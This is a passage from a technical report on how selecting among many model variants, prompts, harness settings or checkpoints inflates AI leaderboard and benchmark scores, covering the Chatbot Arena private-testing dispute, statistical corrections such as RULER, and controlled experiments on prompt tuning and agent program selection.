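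Arena also denied favoring large companies. It said that any developer could submit as many variants as the system had room for, and that it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere in 2025, two to three times as many as for OpenAI or xAI. Some of the nine were variants that Cohere had entered for the audit itself. Arena said its policy had been public since March 2024, when LMSYS (2024), the research group that founded the site, published rules limiting the leaderboard to models that other people could use. However, Arena also promised that a future policy would explicitly let every company test multiple variants, which matters because the option is of little use to developers who don't know about it.

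Part of the dispute was about what counts as "open." Arena objected to a claim that open-source models had received only 8.8% of the data, saying that open models accounted for 40.9%. The revised paper gives 8.9% for fully open-source models and 29.7% for models with public weights but more restrictive licenses. These total 38.6%, close to Arena's figure.

### Why the estimates of luck differ

Arena's estimate of 11 points comes from a simulation described in its technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*. Arena used the Bradley–Terry model and real voting data to simulate submitting the same model multiple times. With 50 submissions and 3,000 votes for each, the highest rating was about 11 points too high.

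Messing used public Arena data to estimate 45 points for 27 variants. He repeatedly resampled 4,676 matches with human votes to see how much the ratings varied. His estimate is four times Arena's even though it involves fewer variants, mostly because the models in his sample had a median of only 163 matches each.

The standard error formula makes the two estimates comparable. If *N* variants are equally good, luck is expected to inflate the highest rating by a rating's standard error times *m*(*N*), the expected maximum of *N* standard normal draws.

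| Estimate | Variants | Votes each | Standard error | *m*(*N*) | Inflation by this formula | Inflation reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arena | 50 | 3,000 | 6.3 | 2.25 | 14 | 11 |
| Singh and colleagues, identical variants | 50 | 3,000 | 6.3 | 2.25 | 14 | 17.7 |
| Messing, sample | 27 | 163 | 27.2 | 2.00 | 54 | 45 |
| Messing, projection | 27 | 3,464 | 5.9 | 2.00 | 12 | 10 |

The formula predicts that Messing's first estimate is 3.8 times Arena's, and the actual ratio is 4.1. The formula's results are somewhat higher than the simulated ones, probably because it treats every vote as a win or a loss. Arena voters can also declare a tie, which makes the results less variable.

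The second row comes from the appendix of Singh and colleagues' paper, which uses the rule of thumb √(2 ln *N*). This rule overestimates the expected maximum, giving 17.7 points instead of 14. For identical variants with 3,000 votes each, the two sides were therefore less than seven points apart. Messing's projection, which uses 3,464 votes because that was the median for a model at launch, also agrees closely with Arena.

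The companies have not published vote counts for their private variants, but the audit allows a rough estimate. Fifteen of Meta's variants each appeared in 6% to 18% of the matches the researchers sampled on that variant's busiest day. Arena collected about three million votes in its first two years, or roughly 4,000 a day. At that rate, a variant that appeared in a tenth of all matches would receive 3,000 votes in about a week. For Meta's text models, 10 or 15 points is therefore a more realistic estimate of the gain from luck than 45.

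Some entries get fewer votes than that. Arena states in its technical note that models receive at least 3,000, but it wrote in its public reply that it used to announce scores after 2,000. The error bars for the two copies of Aya-Vision-8B suggest they received only about 600 and 1,200 votes. With 1,000 votes per variant, the formula gives a gain of 22 points for the best of 27.

Developers can gain more by selecting among variants when an AI judge replaces human voters. On the same 4,676 matches, Messing estimated that a developer could gain 56 points by choosing among 27 variants scored by one judge with one set of instructions. He later gives 56 points as the inflation on Chatbot Arena, but the figure for Arena's human voters is 45. With more data, at 3,464 matches per model, the projected gain falls to 10 points with human voters but only to 41 with a single judge, because more matches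 do not remove errors due to the choice of judge and instructions. Averaging across three judges and five sets of instructions reduces the 41 points to seven.

#### How quickly new votes remove the luck

Arena says that the rating inflation from selecting a lucky variant soon disappears because visitors keep voting after a model's release. This is right in principle, but the speed depends on how Arena treats the earlier votes. If it adds new votes to the old ones, a variant chosen on 3,000 votes keeps 60% of its inflation after 2,000 new votes and half after 3,000. If it counts only the new votes, the inflation disappears immediately, but the new rating is uncertain until enough votes arrive.

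But companies advertise their scores at launch. Meta put Llama 4's Arena rating in its release announcement, and correcting an inflated rating weeks later would not undo the publicity.

### Whether the variant voters like best is the best model

Arena also notes in its reply that variants with different training or settings may really differ in how much voters like them, which the original simulation ignored. These differences do not disappear with more votes. Arena says that helping companies find their best model is a benchmark's job.

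In an appendix, Singh and colleagues give an example in which a company tests 50 variants, collects 3,000 votes on each, and keeps the best. The variants' true ratings have a standard deviation of 20 points. Singh and colleagues describe the resulting gain of about 56 points as bias. Using the exact expected maximum, the gain is 47 points, of which 43 come from stable differences between the variants and four from luck. New voters would reproduce the 43 points, so they are a real improvement in Arena's sense.

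These points measure improvement in what voters like, which may differ from what a developer wants to measure. Suppose half of the variance in the true ratings comes from usefulness and the other half comes independently from a style that voters enjoy but that doesn't make the answers more useful. The winner would then gain about 21 points from each, and collecting more votes would not separate the two.

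#### Llama 4 Maverick

In its April 2025 announcement of Llama 4 Maverick, quoted by Willison, Meta gave an Arena rating of 1417 for an "experimental chat version". According to heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark*, this put it above OpenAI's GPT-4o and slightly below Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The chat version ranked second, The Decoder reports, but the version people could download was different.

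In a statement reposted by Willison (2025), Arena said that Meta should have made it clearer that the entry was "a customized model to optimize for human preference", and released more than 2,000 of the chat version's matches for the public to inspect. Fortune (2026) later wrote that Meta had been caught manipulating benchmark results. Tuning a model for voters is deliberate optimization, whatever Meta meant to disclose, so this is not a clear case of unintended selection, but it is still useful evidence of what Arena's voters reward.

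The Decoder suggests that Meta may have tuned the chat version to please voters with detailed, clearly formatted answers. Arena has an optional setting called style control, which estimates how much length and formatting influence votes and adjusts the ratings to correct for them. With style control on, the chat version fell from second to fifth, so its style probably won it some votes. Its remaining lead over lower-ranked models could reflect better conversation, or features such as a friendlier tone that style control would miss.

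On a general capability index, Epoch AI's *Llama 4 Maverick* ranks the released version 15th of the 101 models it tracked at the time. That is respectable, but well below the chat version's second place on Chatbot Arena. However, the two leaderboards ranked different sets of models, and the index does not show how capable the chat version was. The case also does not show how much a company can gain by selection alone, because Meta trained the chat version for conversation. Still, if a company's variants differ in style, choosing among them by votes will favor the styles that voters like.

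#### Learning what voters ask

Private testing also benefits a company by showing it what Arena's visitors ask. When Cohere went from one variant to three, the share of Arena's questions it collected rose from 5.9% to 19.4%. Singh and colleagues found that 7.3% of the questions from December 2024 reappeared word for word in January 2025.

To see whether Arena data helps, the researchers trained three versions of the same Cohere model with different shares of it. They tested each against Llama 3.1 8B on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult questions from Arena visitors, with GPT-4o as the judge. They also ran MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

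| Arena data in training | Win rate on ArenaHard | Score on MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate more than doubled, while general knowledge stayed about the same or declined slightly. Arena objects that ArenaHard uses a fixed set of questions and an AI judge, so the result does not show how many rating points the data would add with human voters. Singh and colleagues chose ArenaHard because its rankings correlate 98.6% with Arena's, but that correlation may not hold for models trained specifically on Arena questions. The experiment is good evidence that a model can improve on Arena's type of question without becoming more knowledgeable, but the size of the effect on Arena itself is unknown.

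The mix of questions can also make the metric flawed. Arena's visitors tend to be software developers, and the site limits the length of a question. In one sample of 33,000 conversations, dozens of questions mentioned *Star Trek* and none mentioned Chaucer. A company choosing a variant to summarize long contracts might pick the wrong one if it relied on these votes, even with millions of them.

### Arena's current rules on private testing

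Arena still allows any company to test several variants privately if the system has room, according to its policy dated April 30, 2026, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*. Arena gives each variant an anonymous label, collects at least 1,000 votes unless the company withdraws it, and then shares the results privately. A slightly different version of the policy, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, has the same rules.

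If a company releases a model that it tested anonymously, Arena marks the score as preliminary until the model has enough new votes. In its 2025 reply, Arena said it planned to do this only if a company tested more than ten variants in parallel, and to require 2,000 new votes. The current rule applies however many variants the company tested, but does not specify how many new votes are needed.

Other rules address the problem that Llama 4 exposed. A company that wants to publish a score before its model is generally available must confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one it will release. If the two differ, Arena removes the model from the leaderboard. Once Arena starts testing a public model, the company cannot stop the process, and Arena publishes the score.

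Singh and colleagues had asked for a strict limit on private variants, suggesting three at a time, and for permanent publication of every score. Arena's policy includes neither. A reader who sees a preliminary score therefore knows that the company tested the model privately, but not how many other variants it tested or how many votes they received. Both numbers are needed to estimate the inflation.

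## Statistical audits of fixed AI benchmarks

Chatbot Arena collects new votes after a model's release, but a fixed benchmark uses the same questions for every model, sometimes for a decade. Developers compare many variants on those questions, and researchers who checked in 2019 found that this had damaged the scores' reliability much less than they had feared. Three audits from 2026 nevertheless conclude that many leaderboards cannot identify the best model. Both findings can be right, because a test may separate strong models from weak ones without being precise enough to rank the strongest few.

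### Reused tests that held up

ImageNet is a large collection of labelled photographs for testing image classifiers, programs that name the object in a picture. Researchers had competed on it for almost ten years when Recht, Roelofs and colleagues collected 10,000 new photographs for *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), following the original procedure as closely as they could. They also made a new test for CIFAR-10, a benchmark of smaller images. Existing models scored 11 to 14 percentage points lower on the new ImageNet photographs and 3 to 15 points lower on the new CIFAR-10 images.

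The pattern across models suggests that these large drops had a cause other than overfitting. Later models had been through more rounds of tuning on the old photographs, so overfitting should have hurt them most, but they lost slightly less than earlier models. Each extra point on the old ImageNet test went with 1.1 extra points on the new one, and on CIFAR-10 with 1.7. Recht and colleagues concluded that their new photographs were harder. When they kept only the easiest photographs they had collected, the models nearly regained their original scores. A small bias that affected every model equally is still possible, but the results suggest that a decade of progress on ImageNet was real.

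The contest site Kaggle divides each contest's test data into a public part, which produces the scores that entrants see during the contest, and a private part, which decides the winner. The split is usually random, so the two parts should be equally hard, which makes comparing their scores a cleaner check for overfitting. Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues (2019), in *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, compared the two scores in 120 contests and found little sign of overfitting. Even among the best entries, its effect on accuracy was typically less than one percentage point.

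Most of the exceptions had very small test sets or a non-random split between public and private examples. One contest had only 400 public and 100 private examples. In another, the organizers split recordings of brain activity by person, so the public and private examples came from different people. *Kaggle Chronicles* (2025), a review of the site's first 15 years, also includes contests with large gaps between public and private scores. Those contests were chosen for their large gaps, so they show that the problem occurs but not how often.

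*AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (2025) reports that its authors were "deeply surprised" that thousands of papers could reuse the same data with so little harm. In theory, the harm could have been much greater. If developers choose *k* models without looking at earlier scores, the largest error on a test of *n* questions should be around √(ln *k*/*n*). If earlier scores guide later choices, it can approach √(*k*/*n*). For 1,000 models and ImageNet's 50,000 test photographs, these formulas give 1.2 and 14 percentage points. Someone could approach the higher figure by submitting random guesses, keeping the sets that happened to beat chance, and combining them by majority vote.

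Real developers don't work that way, and their models resemble one another. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (Mania, Miller and colleagues, 2019) compared 66 ImageNet models. On average, two models were both right or both wrong on 85% of the photographs, compared with the 62% expected if their errors were unrelated. For two models of average accuracy, that is a correlation of about 0.6, so the effective number of trials is much smaller than 66.

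Mania and colleagues also calculated how many models could be tested on ImageNet with a 95% probability that every score is within one point of the model's true accuracy. The standard calculation guarantees this for about 257,000 models chosen in advance. Allowing for similarity between models raises the number about fourfold. They consider similarity only part of the explanation. Another possible part is that developers often ignore any result that doesn't beat their previous best, so they learn less about the test from each score.

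### How much of the leader's score is luck

Many tests of language models are far smaller than ImageNet. SWE-bench Verified, for example, has 500 programming tasks from 12 software projects. Xu and colleagues analyzed the results of 173 entries in a snapshot from February 2026, where each entry is a model together with the software that lets it work on the tasks. This report uses the snapshot as a data set, not as a measure of what current models can do.

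Two entries shared first place with 79.2%. Xu and colleagues estimate how much of such a score is luck with a method they call RULER, which uses random draws from the existing tasks to imitate new tests:

1. Draw 268 of the 500 tasks at random, with repeats, and use the same draw for every entry.
2. Find the entry with the highest score on that draw, and subtract its score on all 500 tasks.
3. Repeat this 5,000 times and average the differences.
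4. Multiply the average by √(268/500), or 0.73, because a small draw contains more luck than the full test.

The draws are smaller than the test because the gaps between the leading entries are partly accidental. Suppose two equally good entries happen to score 79% and 78%. Full-size draws of 500 tasks would reproduce the one-point gap as if it were real, so the second entry would lead too rarely and the estimate of luck would be too low. Scores vary more in smaller draws, so an accidental gap matters less.

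These corrections also shrink real gaps between models. Xu and colleagues simulated two models that solve 50% and 60% of tasks on average. The better model almost always wins, so luck adds less than 0.01 points to the winning score, but RULER subtracts 0.18 points. RULER works better when the models are close in ability. With true rates of 50% and 50.5%, luck adds 1.2 points and RULER removes 1 point.

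For SWE-bench Verified, RULER subtracts 0.9 points from the leaders, which lowers their scores to 78.3%. Across 14 benchmarks the correction ranges from 0.09 to 3.86 points, and it exceeds one point on seven of them. Six of the 14 illustrate the range:

| Benchmark | Tasks | Entries | Leader's score | Correction (points) | Entries in top group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiveBench, instruction following | 50 | 81 | 86.8 | 3.86 | 19 |
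| Tau2-Bench, airline service | 50 | 7 | 69.0 | 3.07 | 5 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 | 173 | 79.2 | 0.90 | 13 |
| AlpacaEval 2 | 805 | 208 | 77.8 | 0.54 | 3 |
| Tau2-Bench, telecom service | 114 | 7 | 98.2 | 0.18 | 1 |
| WildBench v2 | 988 | 63 | 79.8 | 0.09 | 2 |

Short tests generally need larger corrections. The telecom test is an exception because its leader is so far ahead.

The last column also comes from these draws. RULER records the ranks that each entry reaches, discards the most extreme fifth of them, and groups neighboring entries whose remaining ranges have a rank in common. On SWE-bench Verified, the two leaders each came first in about 30% of the draws and the third-placed entry in 26%. The top group has 13 entries. It grows to 24 if the ranges cover 95% of the draws instead of 80%, so its size depends partly on how cautious the analyst is. Entries in the same group aren't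 necessarily equally good, because a draw of 268 tasks is less precise than the full test and can fail to separate entries that all 500 tasks would.

The top score on SWE-bench Verified rose 13 times in 2025, and seven of those increases were smaller than the estimated inflation of 0.9 points. Xu and colleagues advise developers to claim a record only when their lead exceeds the estimated inflation. This is a rough guide, because the old record was probably inflated too, and subtracting one score from the other cancels some of the luck. The 0.9-point estimate also applies to the leaders in the February snapshot, not to each earlier record holder.

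#### Checking the correction on unused tasks

To test RULER, Xu and colleagues split each of 14 benchmarks in half at random 200 times. Each time, they ranked the entries on one half and scored the winner again on the other. The winner's score on the first half was off by 2.38 points on average, and RULER reduced the error to 0.73.

Scores on a half-length test vary by chance about 1.4 times as much as scores on the full test, so the 2.38 points correspond to roughly 1.7 on the complete benchmarks. RULER's corrections for those benchmarks average 1.3 points, so it seems to remove most of the inflation but not all.

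A correction that works on average can still be wrong for a particular leaderboard. Xu and colleagues also simulated 100 benchmarks that resembled SWE-bench Verified but had known true scores. RULER cut the winner's average inflation from 1.41 points to 0.21, but the typical error in a single winner's score (the root mean square error) fell only from 1.97 points to 1.55. The corrected score of 78.3% is therefore less biased than the uncorrected 79.2%, but it could still be off by more than a point.

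### How many hidden variants a lead can survive

RULER can correct only for entries on the leaderboard. The Chatbot Arena audit attributed 27 privately tested variants to Meta. If a developer tested that many and submitted only one, RULER could not correct for the other 26.

Outsiders can't count those variants, so Yang and Chen (2026), in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, calculate how many hidden variants there could have been before the published lead stopped being convincing. They measure the lead by *z*, the gap between the published model's score and a rival's, divided by the standard error of the gap. If the developer tested only one model, and it was no better than the rival, *z* would exceed 1.645 5% of the time.

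With *k* variants, luck is most likely to produce a big lead when all of them are exactly as good as the rival. The chance that the best one leads by more than *z* is then the average, over a standard normal variable *H*, of

1 − Φ( (*z* − √ρ *H*) / √(1 − ρ) )^*k*

Here *H* is luck that all the variants' leads have in common, and ρ is the correlation between any two leads. Once *H* is fixed, the remaining luck is independent, so the *k*th power is the chance that every variant stays below *z*. The correlation between leads is

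ρ = 1 − (1 − *w*) / (2(1 − *b*))

where *w* is the correlation between the scores of two variants and *b* is the correlation between a variant's score and the rival's. If the variants resemble one another no more than they resemble the rival, ρ is still 0.5, because every lead subtracts the same rival's score.

A developer with 27 variants has to clear a higher bar than 1.645, but the bar falls as the variants become more alike. With *b* at 0.5, the thresholds are:

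| Correlation between variants, *w* | Lead needed, *z* | Independent variants with the same threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 0.42 | 2.77 | 18.5 |
| 0.56 | 2.68 | 14.0 |
| 0.71 | 2.54 | 9.2 |
| 0.86 | 2.31 | 4.8 |

In this sense, 27 related variants act like 5 to 19 independent ones. Under the mathematics section's definition, which is based on average inflation, they would count as only about 3 to 10. The estimates differ because similarity among variants reduces average inflation more than it reduces the chance of a rare, very large lead.

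Yang and Chen's full result is a "sensitivity curve", which gives the largest number of hidden variants that a lead can survive at each assumed correlation between them. On the first version of the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of open models, the top model led its rival by 2.61 standard errors. After allowing for uncertainty in the inputs, Yang and Chen find that this lead survives 8 hidden variants if their correlation is at least 0.56, 11 if it is at least 0.71, and 30 if it is at least 0.86. Surviving 27 requires a correlation of about 0.85.

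The relevant correlation is the lowest between any two variants, not the average. If a developer had 26 near copies and one very different model, the average correlation would be high, but the different model would still give the developer another chance at a lucky score. A lead that passes the test is evidence only that at least one of the variants beats the rival, and a lead that fails may still be real.

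Nobody outside the company can measure the correlation, but public models give some idea of it. In 12 families of related models, the average correlation ranged from 0.66 to 0.86. Yang and Chen also trained their own families. One training method, which made only small changes to the original model, produced variants with a typical correlation of 0.81, while the other methods produced correlations of 0.42 to 0.58. The correlation therefore depends on how a developer makes variants, which is usually private too.

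#### Most leads fail before any correction

Yang and Chen applied their test to all 394 pairs of neighboring ranks on the first version of the leaderboard. In 391 pairs, the lead was too small to pass even the ordinary test for a single model, so accounting for hidden selection could not change the verdict. The median lead was 0.17 standard errors.

The result is less informative about the ranking as a whole, because neighbors among 395 models are bound to have similar scores. If each model led the next by the median margin, a model would need to be about ten places ahead of another to pass the test. The leaderboard could still be quite good at separating the top fifty from the bottom fifty.

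The three leads that did pass belonged to the top three models. Yang and Chen's method no longer supports any of them if we assume 27 hidden variants with a correlation of at least 0.56. The second-placed model's lead loses support only because its scores were too closely correlated with its rival's for the method to apply. A Bonferroni correction, which requires no assumption about correlation, still supports that lead. On the leaderboard's second version, the fourth-placed model's lead of 3.01 standard errors holds under every correction.

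#### Which correlation to measure

An auditor might measure how similar two variants are by pooling all the questions and checking how often the models are both right or both wrong. Yang and Chen show that this can be badly misleading. They trained five versions of a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, and tested them on MMLU, which has 14,042 questions on many academic subjects, and GSM8K, which has 1,319 school mathematics problems. The typical correlation between two versions was 0.90 over the pooled questions, but only 0.46 for the score that the leaderboard would use.

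The leaderboard weights each benchmark equally, regardless of length. Scores on shorter benchmarks vary more by chance, so GSM8K accounts for 91% of the random variation in the combined score despite having fewer than 9% of the questions. The correlation between versions was about 0.40 on GSM8K and 0.94 on MMLU. Weighting these correlations by each benchmark's share of the random variation gives about 0.45, close to the measured correlation. Weighting every question equally gives a correlation close to MMLU's.

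With a correlation of 0.90, 27 variants act like about four independent ones, but with 0.46 they act like about 17. An auditor who used 0.90 when the correct figure was 0.46 would set the threshold much too low.

The correlation also depends on what counts as a fresh test. The figure of 0.46 assumes new questions on the same subjects. When Yang and Chen instead assumed that a new version of MMLU might cover a different mix of its 57 subjects, the correlation rose to 0.92. The five model versions are strong and weak in the same subjects, so changing the mix would raise or lower all their scores together.

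### How test settings choose the winner

A benchmark fixes the questions and correct answers, but evaluators still decide how to present the questions and mark the responses. The software and settings that do this are called the harness. Parupudi (2026), in *There Is No Neutral Harness*, gave 12 open models the same 3,679 four-option multiple-choice questions under 26 harness configurations. Twenty-four of these combined six orders of the options with four prompt formats, such as labelling the options with letters or with digits. In these, the model wrote an answer and a program read it. The other two configurations took the option to which the model assigned the highest probability as its answer.

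Four of the 12 models came first under at least one configuration, and eight reached the top three. The four winners did not have equally strong claims:

| Model | Configurations won | Typical margin (questions out of 3,679) |
|---|---|---|
| gemma4-31b | 16 | 181.5 |
| qwen3-14b | 8 | 98.5 |
| llama3.3-70b | 1 | 1 |
| mixtral-8x7b | 1 | 3 |

The last two wins could easily be luck, and mixtral-8x7b loses its win if Parupudi leaves out TruthfulQA, one of the four benchmarks that supplied the questions. But sampling luck is unlikely to explain the results for the first two models. With one plain prompt format, gemma4-31b won under all six option orders when the labels were letters, and qwen3-14b won under all six when they were digits, each time by at least 90 questions.

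The setting more likely has a metric flaw, such as rewarding models for answering in the expected form. A leaderboard that uses one configuration for everyone prevents developers from picking the one they prefer, but that configuration may still favor one model by accident.

Parupudi describes all 26 configurations as equally defensible, which is debatable. Gemma4-31b scored 89% under its best configuration and 31% under its worst, when random guessing would give 25%. A configuration that brings a strong model's score that close to chance is probably a poor measure of its knowledge. The scoring program also marked a reply wrong if it could not find a valid letter or digit, and the published results do not separate those cases from real mistakes.

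If an evaluator instead gave each model its best score from any of the 26 configurations, Gemma4-31b would come first with 88.6%, ahead of another Gemma model with 84.0%. No model would move more than two places from its rank under Parupudi's standard configuration. Taking the best score is also a form of selection, but with 3,679 questions, luck can raise that score only a little. Much of the instability seems to come from configurations that suit some models very badly.

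Parupudi also makes the stronger claim that neighboring models are tied on the questions they both answer "stably". A model answers a question stably if it is right under all 26 configurations or wrong under all 26. Only 72 to 336 of the 3,679 questions are stable for both models in a neighboring pair, and a question can separate the pair only if one model is always right and the other always wrong. Few questions would meet that condition even if one model were clearly better, so the tie is weak evidence that the usual ranking is arbitrary.

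Results depended more on the marking method than on the order of the options. On average, models answered 60% of the questions correctly under every option order, but only 31% under all three marking methods that Parupudi compared. Evaluators who shuffle the options but don't report their marking method may be controlling for the smaller of the two effects.

### Why the old and new results agree

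The 2019 studies and the 2026 audits mostly addressed different questions. The ImageNet models ranged from 21% to 83% accuracy, and with 50,000 photographs the sampling error of the best score was about 0.2 points, so sampling error was very unlikely to make a bad model outscore a good one. On SWE-bench Verified, by contrast, the sampling error of the top score is about 1.8 points, and the top seven entries are within 2.4 points of one another.

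ImageNet models that were nearly tied changed places on the new test. The best model on the old photographs came third on the new ones, and the fourth-place model, originally only 0.4 points behind it, came first. Their new scores both round to 72.2%. Recht and colleagues correctly reported that the order was almost unchanged, but someone who wanted only the best model would have picked a different one using the new test.

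Roelofs and colleagues left changes in rank out of their Kaggle study because many entries with nearly equal scores can swap places through noise alone. In a Kaggle contest on detecting the Higgs boson, with close to 2,000 participants, later resampling found that the winner's first place was secure but that second and third could have been exchanged, according to *Machine Learning scientific competitions and datasets* (2020). The team that led on the public scores had adjusted its settings semi-automatically to raise its score there, and it finished eighth.

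An effect of one percentage point can be small in one study and important in another. Roelofs and colleagues asked whether overfitting undermined progress in machine learning, and a one-point difference in accuracy was too small to do so. On SWE-bench Verified, however, the median record-setting improvement in 2025 was less than one point.

### Flaws and tuning that resampling misses

RULER and the sensitivity curve cannot detect a flaw in the metric, because both estimate results on other questions of the same kind, marked in the same way. WildBench, for example, uses a language model to judge answers. Its correction of 0.09 points means that luck added little to the leader's score, but the judge could still be wrong. Parupudi's experiment changes how the test works, so it can expose some flaws, but only those that its changes affect.

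Adaptive search causes a different problem because RULER draws only from the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, so gains a developer made by tuning an entry to those tasks persist in every draw. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that adaptive submissions can add bias that they don't measure, and Yang and Chen exclude variants that a developer created in response to benchmark scores.

The older studies could detect such tuning because they compared scores on reused data with scores on data that developers had not used for feedback. But their reassuring results came from image classifiers and Kaggle contests, and many of the tests were large. The ARC Prize, a contest in solving abstract puzzles, had reported about 10,000 scores on the same 100 private tasks by 2024, according to *Revisiting the Task of Building Damage Assessment by Satellite Imaging* (2026). Its organizers acknowledged a risk of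 overfitting even though they kept the tasks secret, because every reported score reveals a little about the tasks.

If those 10,000 entries had been independent and equally good, each solving half the tasks on average, luck alone would have raised the best score by about 19 points. The increase would be smaller for real entries because they resemble one another. Entrants who learned from earlier scores could make it larger again, and measuring that effect would require new tasks.

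## Controlled experiments on selecting prompts, answers and programs

Researchers who run a search themselves can measure the winner again on new tasks or with a better metric. They have done this with prompts, programs, checkpoints and single answers.

### Tuned prompts

*Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) used two automatic tuners to search for better prompts for eleven open models. The tuners were random search and DSPy, a program that writes and tests instructions. The models answered mathematics and law questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. Each tuner worked with 100 questions and produced a shortlist, which had ten prompts for random search and six for DSPy. Another 1,251 mathematics questions and 1,101 law questions were available for scoring the shortlists.

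The usual report gives the score of the best prompt on all of those questions. Zhang and colleagues propose a method they call SIREN instead:

1. Stop the search and freeze the shortlist.
2. Split the scoring questions at random into two halves.
3. Score every prompt on one half and give better prompts more weight.
4. Score every prompt on the other half and take the weighted average.
5. Repeat for ten splits and average the results.

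Across 176 combinations of model, subject, tuner and search budget, the best prompt's score averaged 1.85 points above a reference value for SIREN's weighted shortlist. In 109 of these cases, the usual report matched the reference on whether tuning beat the default prompt, while SIREN matched it in 167.

Most of the 1.85 points is probably not luck, because SIREN's weights are nearly equal. A prompt that scores 35% gets 51.2% of the weight, against 48.8% for one that scores 30%, so the reference is close to a plain average of the shortlist. The best prompt should beat that average even without luck.

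Another method in the same experiment better separates a real lead from luck. It picks the best prompt on one half of the questions, scores that prompt on the other half, and averages the results over ten splits. On the held-out questions, the chosen prompts still scored 1.04 points above the reference on average. About one point of the gap therefore reflects a real lead over the rest of the shortlist, and at most about 0.8 reflects luck. The part due to luck could be smaller, since choosing on only half the questions will sometimes select a worse prompt.

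Tuning can appear to help because the winning prompt was lucky or because the reference it was compared with was weak. For the model InternLM on law questions, the best prompt from one random search scored 27.5%, against 26.9% for the default. Winning prompts averaged only 26.3% on held-out questions, so luck could explain the lead. For Llama 3.1, the best prompt scored 32.7% against 31.5% for the default, and winning prompts still averaged 32.1% on held-out questions. The reference was as low as 28.1% only because the shortlist included much weaker prompts, which a developer would not have deployed. With about 1,100 questions, each score has a sampling error of more than a point, so these are illustrations, not firm findings about either model.

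An appendix reports a much smaller average error for the best prompt's score, 0.22 points. This is the regret from the mathematics section, or how much a chooser loses on average because a redraw of the questions can favor a different prompt. The calculation redraws questions from the existing pool, then values the winning prompt by its score on the whole pool. Because this treats the pool scores as true, the figure does not measure luck either.

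A simulation in which every prompt is equally good isolates the effect of luck. On 500 questions, the best of three prompts scored an average of 1.5 points above its true score and the best of 50 scored 4.0 points above, while SIREN's error never exceeded 0.3 points. In 94% of trials, a team that tried 50 prompts appeared to beat an equally good team that tried three. In a similar simulation, a conventional 95% confidence interval around the score of the best of 50 prompts contained the true score only 49.3% of the time, and every interval that missed was too high.

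SIREN's guarantee covers the frozen shortlist and the weighting rule, but not the search that produced the shortlist. Another run of the tuner might produce better or worse prompts. To test how much this matters, Zhang and colleagues reran a random search ten times for one model on law questions. The weighted shortlist from a single run scored 0.5 points below the average prompt that the reruns returned, with a 95% interval from −3.0 to +1.9 points. This interval is too wide to establish whether one run is representative of the whole procedure.

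### Programs written by research agents

MLE-bench tests AI agents on old Kaggle contests. An agent writes and runs many programs, scores each on held-out validation data, and submits one. It earns a medal if the submission would have placed high enough among the human entrants. The programs are the variants, and the contest's hidden test data provide the second measure.

Toledo and colleagues (2025) compared choosing the final program by validation score with choosing it by test score. *AIRA2* (Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues, 2026) reports that choosing by test score raised the share of runs that won medals by 9 to 13 percentage points. No real entrant could choose this way, but the comparison shows that the agents had often already written a better-scoring program than the one they submitted.

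The comparison also overstates the possible gain from better validation, because it uses the test data both to choose the program and to award the medal. If an agent had written ten equally good programs, it would still win more medals by submitting the one with the highest test score. Choosing the program on one half of the test data and awarding the medal on the other half would remove this advantage.

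Hambardzumyan and colleagues, a team mostly at Meta that includes Toledo, built a successor that divides a contest's labelled data once, before the search begins:

- 80% for training, which the agents can see
- 10% for scoring programs during the search, with the labels hidden from the agents
- 10% for choosing the final program, hidden from both the agents and the search

A separate program does all the scoring. Earlier agents reported their own scores, and a bug or a lucky data split could make a poor program look good. Using the same split for every program gives their scores a shared error, which affects the choice less than separate errors do, as the mathematics section explained.

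On 30 contests, the new system beat an average of 81.5% of human entrants after 24 hours and 83.1% after 72, compared with 72.7% for the strongest earlier system. That margin is weak evidence about selection, because the new system also had a different agent design and ran experiments on eight processors at once. The rise between 24 and 72 hours is more relevant, because earlier agents had tended to get worse on test data as they searched for longer. Hambardzumyan and colleagues ran experiments that removed parts of the system, and concluded that noisy evaluation caused this earlier decline and that the agents had not memorized the validation data. In this report's terms, much of the decline came from selection luck, and some came from metric flaws caused by faulty scoring code.

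*What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (2026) examines why agents that repeatedly consult the same validation data often overfit so little. Its title suggests that the explanation is compression. There are only 2^*b* different descriptions of *b* bits, so if a short description is enough to rebuild the winning model, the search has in effect chosen from a limited set, however many programs it tried. A model tuned to accidents of particular validation examples would need a longer description to record those accidents.

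### Checkpoints that will receive more training

Developers often choose a checkpoint partway through development and then train it further. They want the checkpoint that will perform best at the end, but they can only measure how each one performs now. Even a perfectly measured score can therefore mislead them.

In *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR*, Aphale and Liu report that checkpoints that scored higher before reinforcement learning tended to score lower after it. They took checkpoints of two coding models after 1.0 to 5.8 passes through a set of example solutions, a stage known as supervised fine-tuning. They then gave each checkpoint the same reinforcement learning, in which the model practises on problems and a program rewards correct answers. Afterwards, the least fine-tuned checkpoint of the smaller model, Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, solved 80.6% of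 problems at least once in ten attempts, compared with 48.1% for the most fine-tuned, averaged over three runs.

The explanation lies in how this kind of reinforcement learning works. The model writes a group of *g* answers to each problem, and training favors the answers that did better than the group's average. If each answer has a probability *p* of being correct, the average variance of the rewards within a group is

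*p*(1 − *p*)(*g* − 1)/*g*

When *p*, the chance that an answer is correct, is close to zero or one, nearly all the answers get the same reward and the model learns almost nothing. With eight answers per group and a *p* of 5%, 66% of groups contain no correct answer. Too much fine-tuning makes a model's answers less varied, so it has fewer chances to find a solution it would not normally give. The larger model, from DeepSeek, did not show the reversal; reinforcement learning only narrowed the differences between its checkpoints.

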